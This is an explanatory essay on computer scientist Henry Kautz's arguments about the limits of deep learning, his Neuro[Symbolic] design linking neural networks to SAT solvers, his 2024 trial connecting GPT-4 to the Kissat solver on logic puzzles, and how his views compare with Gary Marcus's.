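# Henry Kautz on the limits of deep learning and on fast and slow thinking in AI

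## What did Henry Kautz say neural networks lack?

Henry Kautz is a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, known for his work on automated planning and on programs that solve hard problems in logic. In February 2020 he gave a lecture called "The Third AI Summer", on the history of artificial intelligence (AI), its dangers and what the field should build next, and in 2022 he published an article based on it in *AI Magazine*. By then neural networks, programs that learn from examples, had overtaken the older logic-based methods in most applications. Kautz thought they still lacked the older methods' ability to search quickly and exactly through a very large number of combinations. He compared neural networks to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called fast thinking, and logic to slow thinking.

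Kautz received his doctorate from the University of Rochester in 1987. He worked at Bell Labs and AT&T Laboratories, then taught at the University of Washington and at Rochester. From 2018 to 2022 he ran the division of the US National Science Foundation that funds research on intelligent systems. He gave the lecture in New York at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society he had headed a decade earlier. The lecture came with the AAAI's Robert S. Engelmore Memorial Lecture Award.

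### Neural networks, symbolic AI and search

A neural network consists of many connected units. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by the strength of the connection, adds up the results and passes on a new number. Training adjusts these strengths a little at a time to bring the network's outputs on known examples closer to the correct ones. Deep learning is machine learning with networks of many layers. Such a network represents a concept as a vector, a list of numbers, and related concepts tend to have similar vectors.

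Symbolic AI represents knowledge as explicit statements and uses rules to derive new ones. For example, one rule might be that if X is the father of Z, and Z is the mother of Y, then X is the grandfather of Y. The rule holds for any three people, including people new to the program, and applying it correctly gives an exact result.

Much of symbolic AI comes down to combinatorial search, which means looking for a solution among combinations of choices. Suppose a parcel travels by road or by rail, and both routes pass through Lyon. To work out whether the parcel passes through Lyon without knowing which route it took, one has to check each case in turn. It passes through Lyon if it goes by road and also if it goes by rail, so it certainly passes through Lyon.

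Two cases are easy to check, but every further true/false choice doubles the number of combinations, and 50 choices give 2<sup>50</sup>, or about 10<sup>15</sup>. A computer that checked a billion combinations a second would need 13 days for 50 choices and more than 36 years for 60.

A satisfiability (SAT) solver is a program for problems of this kind. Given a logical formula, it finds true/false values that make the formula true, or proves that none exist, without checking every combination. A typical solver picks a value for one variable, works out what follows, picks another, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. Modern solvers also learn from each contradiction by identifying the few choices that jointly caused it and adding a rule against combining them again. If a formula has 50 variables and the solver finds that two particular choices can never go together, that rule eliminates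 a quarter of all combinations, or about 280 trillion.

Kautz helped to make these programs useful. In 1992 he and Bart Selman showed how to turn a planning problem into a satisfiability problem. The formula has a variable for every possible action at every step ("the truck drives to Paris at step 4") and for every fact that an action might change. Its clauses specify the starting point, the goal, and each action's requirements and effects. Any set of values that satisfies the formula describes a working plan. A year later the two published a local search method that starts from a guess at all the values and repairs it by changing one at a time.

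In 1973 the Lighthill Report, a review of AI for the British government, argued that the field could never overcome the combinatorial explosion of real-world problems, and British funding collapsed. Kautz counts the report among the causes of the first "AI winter", a period when money and interest dried up. He and others then spent decades showing that clever search could control the explosion for many practical problems. He had that achievement in mind when he asked in 2020 what neural networks were missing.

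### Fast and slow thinking

Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made the terms System 1 and System 2 widely known. System 1 is fast, effortless judgement. Kautz's example is seeing a frowning man and grasping his mood at once, without consciously working it out. System 2 is slow, deliberate reasoning. In a January 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Kahneman gave the example of multiplying 27 by 14. A procedure comes to mind instead of an answer, and carrying it out takes effort, fills short-term memory and crowds out other tasks.

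Kautz matched neural networks to System 1 and symbolic reasoning to System 2, as did many others. Kahneman told Fridman that deep learning was more like a System 1 product, since it matches patterns and anticipates what comes next, and that it could not reason.

### Why vectors and search do not mix

Kautz began with what deep learning does well. He described earlier machine learning as working with only two levels, the features of an example and the class it belongs to. Deep networks learn hierarchies of representation, from simple patterns to complex ones. They also capture similarity, which Kautz considered vital for reasoning about most real-world matters. He noted that probability theory leaves similarity out.

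Slow reasoning, on Kautz's account, has to work through a tree of cases, and to do that fast it needs the algorithms inside a SAT solver. Those algorithms run on discrete symbols, so a variable is either true or false, and a branch that leads to a contradiction can be ruled out permanently. Kautz knew of no way for vectors to support fast search of that kind. In *The Third AI Summer*, a later version of the talk for a summer school in Taipei, Kautz (2021) went through several ways of combining networks with logic. One of them builds logical rules into the structure of the network. Researchers had shown, he wrote, that such networks could encode abstraction and part-whole relations, but he listed "true combinatorial reasoning by cases" as an open question.

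Kautz's main example of the power of exact search was a 2016 proof by Marijn Heule and colleagues. They asked whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² share a colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824, but not up to 7,825. Proving the second claim by checking every colouring would mean checking 2<sup>7,825</sup> of them, a number with more than 2,300 digits. The researchers split the problem up, and a SAT solver produced a 200-terabyte proof. It is hard to imagine a system of approximate judgements completing an argument that long, because a single wrong step would spoil it. Kautz also worried that networks that learn a rule from examples, such as the rule for integrating x<sup>n</sup>, come with "no guarantee of correctness".

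Kautz's argument draws on an analogy with psychology and on a specialist's knowledge of algorithms. He ran no experiment comparing networks with solvers, and "no known way" describes the state of the art in 2020, which is weaker than a proof that no way exists. There was already some evidence against his view. In *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (2019), Daniel Selsam and colleagues trained a network to predict only whether a formula has a solution, and found that they could often read the solution off the network's vectors. The network also solved larger problems than those in its training when they let it run longer, so vectors can support some kind of search. But the researchers conceded that their network was much worse than the best SAT solvers, and Kautz's argument was about speed.

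In *Neurosymbolic AI*, a survey of systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020) reported that nobody had yet built a neural network fully capable of combinatorial reasoning. They were unsure whether such reasoning belonged inside a network or was "better left to the devices of a symbolic system".

### Claims that are not Kautz's

Kautz's argument is narrower than a general case against deep learning, and some of the claims associated with it are other people's. In the article, he attributes the claim that deep learning has reached a plateau to Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who argued in a 2019 book that AI needed a new direction.

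Kautz treated learned hierarchies as deep learning's main innovation, and he did not list abstraction among the failings of neural networks. On one slide, he set a picture of features learned by a network beside a hierarchy of cooking actions from his own 1987 work. Other researchers who borrowed Kahneman's theory in the same period gave longer lists of shortcomings. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (2021), for example, Booch, Fabiano and colleagues named adaptability, generalizability, common sense and causal reasoning as human capabilities that AI still lacked.

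Kautz thought a third AI winter unlikely, because this time the technology worked. He dated the first two to 1967–1977 and 1988–2011. In the abstract of the New York lecture, *The Third AI Summer*, Kautz (2020) warned that AI already worked well enough for people to use it against human freedom and dignity.

Kautz's harshest wording is in the Taipei slides. He described what deep learning produces as "a simulacra of human intelligence" that is nothing like the original, and wrote that an octopus's brain is more like a human brain than any deep learning system is. The next slide, titled "It Just Works", makes the point that systems utterly unlike people can still drive powerful applications. The octopus comparison is about how alien these systems are and has little to do with how much they can achieve.

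### Bengio's alternative

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, also thought that current networks were good at System 1 and weak at System 2. But he rejected Kautz's remedy and wanted to build slow thinking inside the network, an approach he called "System 2 deep learning".

He was concerned with a different weakness. Researchers usually test a network on data of the same kind as its training data, and performance can drop when the world changes. People cope better with novelty because they take apart what they know and recombine it. According to AIhub's *#IJCAI2021 invited talks round-up 2* (2021), Bengio proposed to give networks the same ability by dividing them into modules. Units within a module are fully connected, while connections between modules are sparse, and the modules communicate by attention, which picks out the most relevant information.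 Ideally, each module would capture one mechanism of the world, and the network would build a causal explanation of a new situation by combining the modules that apply to it.

Kautz addressed this proposal in the Taipei slides. Citing work by Bengio and Bernhard Schölkopf, he asked why not keep the concepts under deliberation as vectors. He answered that doing so would mean losing the efficient algorithms for satisfying constraints, and he brought up the 200-terabyte proof at this point.

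Kautz and Bengio were partly talking about different problems. Driving in an unfamiliar country requires recombining old knowledge, which doesn't take a SAT solver. But timetabling a thousand exams without a clash is the kind of search problem Kautz had in mind, and flexible recombination is little help with it. An advantage of Bengio's design is that a single training method can improve every part of it. Yann LeCun, another winner of the 2018 prize, expected even less change. Fridman told Kahneman that LeCun thought pattern matching would come to look like System 2 without major changes to the networks.

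### Does Kahneman's theory support the analogy?

Kahneman's own remarks give Kautz's picture mixed support. In a public conversation with Bengio, LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton at the AAAI conference where Kautz lectured, Kahneman said that System 1 "certainly knows language" and that System 2 involves "certain manipulation of symbols". D'Avila Garcez and Lamb took this as backing for a layer of symbolic reasoning on top of deep learning. The remark about System 2 fits Kautz's picture, but the one about System 1 is awkward for anyone who assigns all symbols to System 2.

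Kahneman pressed that point ten months later at *AI Debate 2* (2020), an online event that Marcus moderated. His talk was titled "System 1 is not non-symbolic". In the transcript that HackerNoon published, he says System 1 is far too rich to be called non-symbolic. It holds a model of the world and constantly checks events against it, which is why surprise is automatic. Because surprise also depends on a sense of what is normal, he argued, common sense and causality must belong to System 1.

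This is a problem for the pairing of deep learning with System 1. Kahneman had said in January that deep learning lacked any grasp of causality. If causality is part of fast thinking, then the networks of 2020 were an incomplete System 1, and adding a logical reasoner would not have fixed that. The pairing of System 2 with logical reasoning is loose too, because much of what Kahneman meant by System 2 is not the kind of work a SAT solver does. Multiplying 27 by 14, for example, is slow and effortful, but it follows a fixed procedure and involves no search through cases.

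Some psychologists doubt that the mind has two systems at all. Kahneman himself called the word "system" misleading, though useful, and preferred to think of System 1 as a family of activities. David Melnikoff and John Bargh, in *The Mythical Number Two* (2018), objected that the supposed features of each type of thinking, such as speed, effort, awareness and intention, do not reliably occur together. A process can have some features of each type, in which case dividing thinking into two explains little. In Kahneman's account, for example, a strong chess player sees only good moves, instantly and without effort, but only after years of deliberate practice.

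Kautz replied to such objections that he wanted to build useful systems, not to offer a model of the brain. In the slides he described his goal as expert reasoning rather than common sense, and as "a step toward superintelligence, not human intelligence". He observed that reasoning through large numbers of cases is rare in ordinary animal life but common in business. People are also bad at it. Nobody could carry out the colouring proof in their head, however slowly they thought.

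With this reply, the claim about search would stand even if psychologists abandoned the theory of two systems. But the reply also removes most of the support that the analogy seemed to provide. If the goal is not to reproduce human thought, the fact that people think both fast and slow is no reason to expect that combining a neural network with a logical reasoner would be enough for intelligence. Someone would have to build such a system to show that it is.

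## How would a neural network use a symbolic reasoner?

Kautz proposed putting a neural network in charge and having it call a symbolic reasoner whenever a problem needs search. He named this design Neuro[Symbolic]. It is the last of the six ways of combining neural and symbolic AI in his 2022 article, and the one he favoured. In 2024 he tried a simple version, with the language model GPT-4 as the network and a SAT solver as the reasoner.

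### Which part is in charge

In Kautz's notation, the part outside the square brackets runs the system and calls the part inside as a subroutine, a helper program that does one job and returns the result. AlphaGo, the Go program that DeepMind built in 2016, is Symbolic[Neuro], the reverse of Neuro[Symbolic]. Its outer program searches through possible sequences of moves and calls a neural network to estimate how good each position is. AlphaGo therefore searches on every move. A Neuro[Symbolic] system would mostly recognise, remember and react, and would search only when its network detected a need to.

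One of Kautz's other four designs is ordinary deep learning with symbols, such as words, as input and output. In another, a network turns raw data into symbols and passes them to a reasoner. In a third, a network learns from examples generated by symbolic rules, and in the fourth, logical rules are built into the network's structure.

In the Taipei slides, Kautz wrote of putting "true symbolic reasoning inside a neural engine", and d'Avila Garcez and Lamb described the design in almost the same words. In Kautz's diagram, the reasoner is a separate program, and a decoder and an encoder connect it to the network. It is not made of artificial neurons, though the phrase could suggest that.

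### A mouse in a maze

Kautz's example is a mouse that has to find its way to some cheese. The mouse's neural network represents the cheese and the maze as vectors, which must be translated into discrete symbols before a reasoner can use them. In Kautz's account, this translation happens in an "attention schema", a term he took from the neuroscientist Michael Graziano. Graziano theorizes that the brain builds a model of its own attention to monitor and control that attention, and that consciousness arises from this model.

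Kautz stressed that the schema differs from attention. A network can attend to many concepts at once, each to some degree. When its attention to one becomes very high, the decoder turns that concept into a symbol and writes it into the schema. For the mouse, the schema might hold symbols for the cheese, the walls and the mouse's own position.

If a goal appears in the schema, in this case `Go_To(Cheese)`, the network starts the reasoner. Kautz described this moment as "I'm not just perceiving or remembering, I'm consciously thinking!" The reasoner searches over the symbols in the schema and returns a plan to go forward one step, turn left, and go forward three steps. The encoder translates the plan back into vectors, and the network acts on it.

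The network can also stop a search that is taking too long. Even a good SAT solver can take exponential time on a hard problem, and at some point it is better to act without a finished plan than to keep searching.

The reasoner depends on the decoder for its facts. If the decoder leaves out a wall, the reasoner's plan may send the mouse into that wall even though its logic is correct. Kautz did not explain in the slides how the decoder would learn which facts a problem requires, and this was the weak point of his 2024 trial.

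### Training a network around a solver

Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each connection's strength would reduce the network's error. This requires small changes in the network to produce small changes in the output. A SAT solver's output consists of true and false values, which cannot change gradually. A tiny change in the network either leaves the formula the same or alters it, and altering one line can flip the whole answer. With no slope to follow, gradient descent cannot trace an error back through the solver to the part of the network that produced the formula.

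Kautz agreed, but replied that nobody would want to trace errors back through "a trillion inference steps" anyway. The network could treat the solver as a black box and learn from its inputs and outputs, using other optimization methods.

Reinforcement learning now does roughly this for language models. A model attempts a problem many times, calling an outside program along the way, and training makes the attempts that ended in a correct answer more likely. Gradient descent still adjusts the model, but the gradients do not have to pass through the outside program. The training signal is poorer as a result, because a wrong final answer does not show which line of a formula was at fault. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), an experiment on number puzzles, sampled 16 attempts at each puzzle. When all 16 failed, the model had little to learn from.

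Kautz also predicted that the network would call the solver less often with practice, as it learned to produce the solver's kinds of answers itself. People do something similar when long practice makes a slow skill fast. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In *Learning to Use Tools*, calls rose from fewer than one per attempt to about one during training, while accuracy improved. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports a much larger rise on competition mathematics, where Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, went from 2.2 rounds of tool calls to 6.8, more than the researchers estimated it could reasonably need. The researchers attributed this to the reward, which depended only on the final answer and so did not penalize extra calls.

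In *SpatialCLI* (2026), a project on spatial reasoning, researchers trained a model on some examples that used tools and some that didn't. Its average fell from 2.00 tool calls per question to 1.27. But a version trained only on the examples with tools fell to 1.28, so learning to manage without tools does not explain the drop.

*Anatomy of a Sound Neural Reasoner* (2026), a study of a puzzle solver that combines a network with search, gives Kautz's prediction more support. The network learned to fill in the whole solution at once, and the search no longer improved accuracy. However, these puzzles came with plenty of clues, and the result does not extend to problems where a solver has to guess and backtrack many times. On present evidence, a network will learn to do the solver's work itself when the answers are easy enough to learn, but practice alone does not make it call the solver less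 often. A reward that penalized each call might, and it would suit a design in which the network is supposed to monitor the resources its searches use.

Kautz also acknowledged that the scheme handles only logical reasoning. He thought it could be extended to probability by using a reasoner that works out how likely a conclusion is. It probably could not be extended to reasoning by similarity, he thought, so the network would still do that.

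### GPT-4 and the three houses

The mouse was only an illustration, but by 2024 Kautz could use a large language model to write logical formulas. Large language models are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then usually trained further to follow instructions. In *Tools Are All You Need*, Kautz (2024) connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to a SAT solver called Kissat, as part of an argument that a language model with reasoning tools is enough for true intelligence.

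Kautz instructed GPT-4, in plain English, to write out any logical formula it needed to solve in a set format. A small program he had written recognised the format, converted the formula into the form solvers accept, ran Kissat and returned the result as text for GPT-4 to read next. The result was either a list of the statements that are true in one solution or a notice that no solution exists. GPT-4's written output did the job that Kautz had earlier given to the attention schema.

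*Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026), a review of methods for predicting when machines will fail, still found few or no examples of Neuro[Symbolic]. It describes the design as a network that writes a symbolic version of a problem and triggers a symbolic system when needed. A language model that calls a solver fits that description. Kautz evidently thought so too, since he called his October 2024 workshop talk "Neuro-symbolic AI, or Are We Already There?" In the abstract, published in the proceedings *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (edited by Nerode and Liu, 2024), he claimed only a "base-level integration" of fast and slow reasoning.

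Kautz made up the trial's first puzzle. Three houses, A, B and C, stand in a row. Alice, Bob and Charles own one each, and each house has a different pet: a bird, a cat or a dog. Alice's house has the cat, the dog's house is not next to the cat's, and Charles's house is to the right of Alice's. The task is to work out who owns each house and which pet lives there.

Without the solver, GPT-4 reasoned step by step and considered two arrangements. It put Alice and the cat in A, Charles and the bird in B, and Bob and the dog in C, which satisfies every clue. Then it tried Alice and the cat in B and reasoned that the dog could not be next to B, but put the dog in A, which is next to B. It rejected the first arrangement and chose the second as the only one that worked.

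With the solver available, GPT-4 wrote a formula instead. It used 18 variables, one for every pairing of a house with an owner or a pet, and 33 conditions. Five of them show how the translation works:

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `(OR OwnerAisAlice OwnerBisAlice OwnerCisAlice)` | Alice owns at least one of the houses |
| `(NOT (AND OwnerAisAlice OwnerAisBob))` | Alice and Bob do not both own house A |
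| `(IMPLIES OwnerAisAlice PetAisCat)` | If Alice owns A, the cat lives in A |
| `(IMPLIES PetBisCat (NOT (OR PetAisDog PetCisDog)))` | If the cat lives in B, the dog lives in neither A nor C |
| `(IMPLIES OwnerAisAlice (OR OwnerBisCharles OwnerCisCharles))` | If Alice owns A, Charles owns B or C |

Kissat's solution put Alice and the cat in A, Charles and the bird in B, and Bob and the dog in C. GPT-4 translated it into English and this time checked it correctly against the clues.

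But the formula has two solutions. The clues fix Alice in A and all three pets, but Charles may live anywhere to Alice's right, so he and Bob can swap houses B and C. Kissat stopped at one solution, as SAT solvers normally do. GPT-4 presented that solution as the answer, and Kautz did not mention the other. The answer would be unique if "to the right of" meant "immediately to the right of", but GPT-4 did not encode the clue that way. GPT-4 could have checked for a second solution by adding a condition that excludes the first and calling the solver again.

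### The ambassadors, and Jack, Anne and George

The next puzzle came from a website that publishes a new one each day. Four ambassadors stand in a row, and the solver has to work out each one's country, tie colour, years of experience and field of expertise from eleven clues. This time the puzzle did not state that every property takes a different value for each person. Human readers assume this, but GPT-4 left it out of its formula, which therefore allowed far too many solutions.

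Kautz fixed this with a longer prompt. He used a small example about John, Mary, two houses and two pets to explain what such puzzles have in common: everyone has a value for each property, and no two people share a value. He also told GPT-4 to decide first whether a problem was of this type, and to ask when it was unsure. He reported that GPT-4 then encoded the ambassador puzzle correctly.

GPT-4 translated the ambassador puzzle into a formula incorrectly. One clue places the person in the yellow tie somewhere to the left of the ambassador with two years of experience. GPT-4 wrote conditions for a yellow tie in positions 1, 2 and 3, but did not rule out position 4, the rightmost. The solution printed in the paper's appendix breaks the clue by putting the yellow tie in position 4 and the ambassador with two years of experience in position 3. The condition for the purple tie has the same gap.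 As a result, the formula has six solutions, and only the one with the ties in the order red, yellow, purple, blue fits the puzzle. GPT-4 was inconsistent between puzzles, since in the house puzzle it had included the matching condition that Alice cannot own the last house.

The third puzzle requires a deduction. Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne. She may or may not be married, and she is looking at George, who is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried, and if she is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at her.

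GPT-4 mistakenly added the conclusion to the formula as one more condition. A solution would then show only that the conclusion is consistent with the facts. "Anne is married" and "Anne is unmarried" are each consistent with the facts too, but neither follows from them. To prove that a conclusion follows, one adds its negation and checks that no assignment satisfies the resulting formula. After Kautz explained this in another prompt, GPT-4 negated the conclusion and Kissat found that the formula had no solution. GPT-4 then correctly answered yes and went through both cases.

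### What the solver guarantees

Kautz concluded that GPT-4, though poor at logic by itself, could with a few prompts recognise logical problems, translate them, call a solver and interpret the result. The trial shows that each step can work but gives little evidence of how often, because Kautz used three puzzles and reported no success rate. He also wrote the corrections by hand after seeing what had gone wrong, which took an expert's knowledge of how to encode problems for a solver. For the puzzle about Anne, he told GPT-4 to call the solver rather than solve the problem itself, so that example did not test whether the network can decide when to search, which is central to Neuro[Symbolic]. In a later and larger test, Kesseli, O'Hearn and Cabral (2025) reported in *Logic.py* that giving a model a constraint solver produced a gain of 65 percentage points on a benchmark of similar puzzles.

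In the ambassador puzzle, the remaining error was in GPT-4's formula, which did not match the question. Kissat solved the formula correctly. *Position* (2026), which argues for adding symbolic methods to neural networks, likewise has the network supply the specification and the symbolic part ensure only that the answer satisfies it. The paper also points out that checking a proposed solution is much faster than finding one. But a check against GPT-4's formula would have passed the wrong answer about the ties. A person or program would have had to check the answer against the eleven clues in English.

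Kautz still regards missing information as a central difficulty. On the page for his spring 2026 course on AI agents, Kautz (2026) writes that a leading language model can learn from examples in its prompt to translate word problems into Schema, a logic language he designed. But problem statements usually omit "obvious" background knowledge, and he suggests a student project to write a program that finds this knowledge and adds it to the formula. The rule that no two ambassadors wear the same tie is a small example of such omitted knowledge.

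### Why the solver stays outside the network

Kautz accepted that a neural network could in principle do all the reasoning itself, which would avoid the fragile step of translation into logic. Neural networks are Turing-complete, which means that a suitable one could carry out any computation that a computer can, and researchers had taught networks simple algorithms such as sorting. But he thought that building something as complex as a theorem prover out of a neural network would be "computationally perverse", and he saw no good reason to ignore two thousand years of work on formal languages and seventy years of work on automated proof.

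A SAT solver needs far less computation for each step than a large neural network. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion adjustable numbers and uses nearly all of them to produce each word or piece of a word. A SAT solver can set a variable to true and work out an immediate consequence in a handful of operations. Over the millions of steps in a hard search, the difference in computation becomes enormous.

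Kautz's puzzles were far too small to test this argument. There are only 36 ways to assign the owners and pets to the three houses, and GPT-4 had come across a correct one without help. Its mistake was misjudging whether two houses were adjacent.

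## How do Kautz's views on language models differ from Gary Marcus's?

Kautz and Marcus both think that language models reason better with symbolic tools, but they disagree about what the combination can achieve. In a 2024 paper, Kautz argued that a language model with reasoning tools is enough for true intelligence, and that such a model may even be conscious. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, thinks that current models use tools unreliably and lack genuine understanding. Two years before the paper, Kautz's opinion of language models was about as low as Marcus's.

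### Kautz's change of mind

In the 2022 article, Kautz called language models "statistical monkeys at typewriters" and wrote that such systems cannot think, feel or understand. But he was impatient with Marcus. In their 2019 book *Rebooting AI*, Marcus and Davis describe their campaign for a different kind of AI as a lonely fight. Kautz replied that they were in "violent agreement" with deep learning researchers about combining the two approaches.

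Marcus tells this history differently. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he wrote that Hinton, LeCun and other leaders of deep learning had spent a decade disparaging neuro-symbolic AI, and him personally. Bengio's wish to keep slow reasoning inside the network also suggests that Kautz overstated the agreement.

By August 2024, when Kautz drafted "Tools Are All You Need", his tone had changed completely. He wrote that AI researchers had spent 50 years predicting that AI was 50 years away, and that most still insisted true AI was at least a decade off even after GPT-4 "woke up" in 2023. He did not mention his earlier verdict. His basic design had hardly changed, but he now thought more highly of the network.

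The paper's wording may not be final. Kautz's University of Virginia page, *Neurosymbolic Reasoning*, lists it as a 2025 article in *AI Magazine* with the issue still to be announced.

Kautz thought that the case against existing AI consisted of two objections: language models make mistakes in reasoning, and the transformer, the network design behind them, cannot support intelligence. He answered the first by noting that people make mistakes too, and that models, like people, can often correct an error once someone points it out. He conceded that the models were erratic in a way people are not, sometimes solving hard problems but consistently failing fairly simple ones. He took this to mean only that their intelligence was not human. He answered the second objection with an argument about what intelligence consists of.

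### The six-step argument

Kautz's argument runs as follows:

1. Intelligence consists of Type I thinking, Type II thinking and consciousness. (Type I and Type II are his names for System 1 and System 2.)
2. Language models are capable of Type I thinking.
3. They can do Type II thinking by using formal reasoning tools.
4. They can reflect on what they think and do, which indicates that they may be conscious.
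5. It is therefore reasonable to hypothesize that they are intelligent.
6. Experiments on how their intelligence arises will uncover universal truths about intelligence.

Kautz did not defend the definition in step 1. He included consciousness because he expected a sceptic to ask about it, but this makes his conclusion harder to reach. By this definition, a machine that solved every problem anyone gave it would still not be intelligent unless it was conscious. The definition also leaves out lasting learning. GPT-4's connection strengths stayed fixed after training, so it could not learn anything from one conversation to use in the next.

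As examples of Type I thinking, Kautz cited language models' ability to recognize images, understand and produce sentences, and translate. He added that no other kind of machine learning system could reliably generalize from a single example, as people do. That claim is too strong, because in 2015 Brenden Lake and colleagues published a program that learned new handwritten characters from one example each, though language models generalize across a far wider range of tasks.

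A bigger gap is causality, which Kahneman placed in System 1 and Kautz did not discuss. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (2026), Vaishak Belle and Marcus argue that neural networks cannot effectively tell causation from correlation. If they and Kahneman are right, language models have only part of Type I thinking.

Kautz's evidence for Type II thinking was his trial of GPT-4 with the SAT solver Kissat, which shows that the method can work. But he drew a conclusion about language models from it, even though Kissat did the searching and any slow thinking was done by the two programs together. Elsewhere in the paper, he wrote more carefully that a model "augmented with reasoning tools" is sufficient.

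Kautz also made that claim much more boldly than his argument allows. He said he meant his title "quite literally", but in his summary he reached only a reasonable hypothesis. If a model may be conscious, and intelligence requires consciousness, it follows only that the model may be intelligent. He did not claim that transformers were the best possible design, and he named one of LeCun's architectures as the most promising candidate to go beyond them.

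Finally, Kautz proposed that at least a small community of researchers assume that language models are intelligent and conscious, and then ask how. He compared this to physicists who work out the consequences of the many-worlds hypothesis without knowing whether it is true. Researchers could study a language model as they would a simple laboratory organism, removing parts of it, stimulating others and tracing the connections, all much faster than in an animal.

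Such experiments are useful, but they do not depend on the assumption. Someone who thinks GPT-4 is an unconscious text predictor can still investigate how it solves a puzzle. It is also unclear why the results would be universal, since Kautz considered the models' intelligence non-human. He said that one advantage over experiments on people and higher animals was freedom from ethical problems, but if the models were conscious, as researchers are supposed to assume, cutting pieces out of them might raise the same problems.

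### From reflection to consciousness

The fourth step is the weakest. Kautz dismissed the idea that consciousness is a special kind of subjective experience as untestable and "rather mystical". He preferred Graziano's attention schema theory because it was the most concrete one he had found. He asked whether a chat system has a model of its own attention, as the theory requires, and answered that language models frequently reflect on their own past statements and steps in reasoning.

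When GPT-4 comments on something it wrote earlier, that text is part of its input, and it can comment on it much as it would on anyone else's. A model of attention would instead have to represent what the network is attending to and help to control it. Kautz gave no evidence that GPT-4 has such a model. In his 2021 example of the mouse in a maze, engineers would build the attention schema as a component, whereas in 2024 he inferred one from what a chatbot wrote.

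A model's written account of its reasoning may also be inaccurate. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (2025), on the *Communications of the ACM* website, Marcus describes work by the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who found that written reasoning does not always match what a model does. Sometimes the reasoning looks correct but the answer is wrong. Written reasoning is therefore weak evidence that a model has self-knowledge, and even weaker evidence that it is conscious.

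Language models learn from huge amounts of text in which people describe their own thoughts, so they would probably produce similar descriptions whether or not they were conscious. Kautz expected sceptics to call the models' reflection a pretence. He noted that most users come to believe GPT-4 is conscious, but recognised that sceptics would say people are easily fooled.

He replied that people are reluctant to grant consciousness to anything non-human. He pointed out that Western science only began to take animal consciousness seriously in the 1990s. This is a good reason to keep an open mind about machines, but it is not evidence that any machine is conscious. The case for animal consciousness also rests partly on how closely many animals' brains resemble ours.

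Kautz also asked GPT-4 whether it was conscious. It answered no, and when he asked whether it had been instructed to say so, it answered yes. Kautz called the denial "questionable". He was right to distrust it, but an answer dictated by training is not evidence for or against consciousness, and the same would be true if OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to say that it was conscious.

### Marcus on scaling and tools

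Marcus mainly argues against the idea that larger networks trained on more data will eventually become generally intelligent. Since 1998 he has argued that networks generalize well to cases resembling their training data but tend to fail outside that range. In an experiment he published in 1999, seven-month-old infants could extrapolate in a way that the standard networks of the time could not.

Belle and Marcus also complain that networks need a great deal of data, do not easily absorb expert knowledge, and make it hard to find out why they gave a particular answer. Nor can a network guarantee that its output will obey a rule, because it calculates how probable each possible output is and may produce one that breaks the rule. Scaling can make such outputs rarer, but a system that must never break the rule needs something else to enforce it.

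The two conclude that neuro-symbolic AI is probably necessary for progress but will not be sufficient. They think reliable answers about objects in the world require a world model, and that neuro-symbolic methods can provide one.

They count a language model that runs code as neuro-symbolic. In one of their examples, someone asks ChatGPT for the distance between Chicago and Tokyo. The model might get this wrong on its own, but an extension turns the question into a symbolic lookup in Wolfram Alpha, a program that calculates and looks up facts.

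In a footnote, Belle and Marcus leave open the disputed question of whether a Python interpreter is neuro-symbolic in the same way as a SAT solver. The distinction matters because a SAT solver determines how to find a solution once it has the formula, while a Python interpreter runs whatever steps the model has written, even if they are a bad way to search.

Marcus does regard all this as vindication. He thinks OpenAI and xAI proved him right by accident, as the title of his essay on their models o3 and Grok 4 indicates. He wrote that the leading edge of AI was moving towards neuro-symbolic methods "quietly and without public acknowledgement". In the 2026 paper, he and Belle argue that this silence has misled people into crediting language models with reasoning abilities that come partly from the symbolic programs attached to them.

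Marcus thinks the approach has been vindicated, but not the models. Discussing an Apple study in which reasoning models failed at larger versions of a simple disc-moving puzzle, he wrote that models can at best make up for their weaknesses by writing Python code, and that "even this is not reliable". According to Belle and Marcus, this is because models usually lack the common sense needed to turn a word problem into a calculation and do not seem to understand reliably how to use the tools.

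The evidence for those two gaps is old. It comes from a 2023 article by Marcus and Davis, and the Apple study tested models from the first half of 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, and Belle and Marcus offer no newer test of tool use.

Marcus's position is also hard to test on models that use a code interpreter, because he can credit the symbolic part when they succeed and blame the language model when they fail. A proper test would have to measure how well models reason without any tools.

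### What the disagreement comes down to

Kautz and Marcus want similar AI systems. Kautz hoped that tools would make a language model's abilities a "strict extension of human ability", and Marcus wants to combine human adaptiveness with the brute force and reliability of computers. When people defend language models by saying that humans also fail at long puzzles, Marcus replies that this is why we invented computers. Kautz had used a similar defence, but he agreed that anyone who wants to use these models in practice needs them to reason correctly.

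Kautz and Marcus both cite Kambhampati, but for different results. Kautz cites him for showing that a language model can translate planning problems into a formal language for an outside planner to solve, while Marcus cites him for showing how badly models reason without such help. These results can both be true, and Kautz's case for tools depends on both.

Kautz and Marcus disagree about how well language models can translate problems into formal language. Kautz thought that the models were already good at recognising when to use a tool and at writing the request. He saw the remaining work as developing prompts for more kinds of problem and finding ways to supply background knowledge. He suspected that models would be good at finding that knowledge, because people usually recall relevant facts quickly and without effort. Marcus, however, thinks this is where the models lack common sense.

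GPT-4's handling of the ambassador puzzle could support either Marcus or Kautz. It left out the unstated rule that no two ambassadors share a field of expertise, as Marcus would expect, but included it when prompted, as Kautz would expect. To decide between them, one could measure how often a model translates unfamiliar problems correctly without an expert to correct it. A high enough success rate would refute Marcus on this point.

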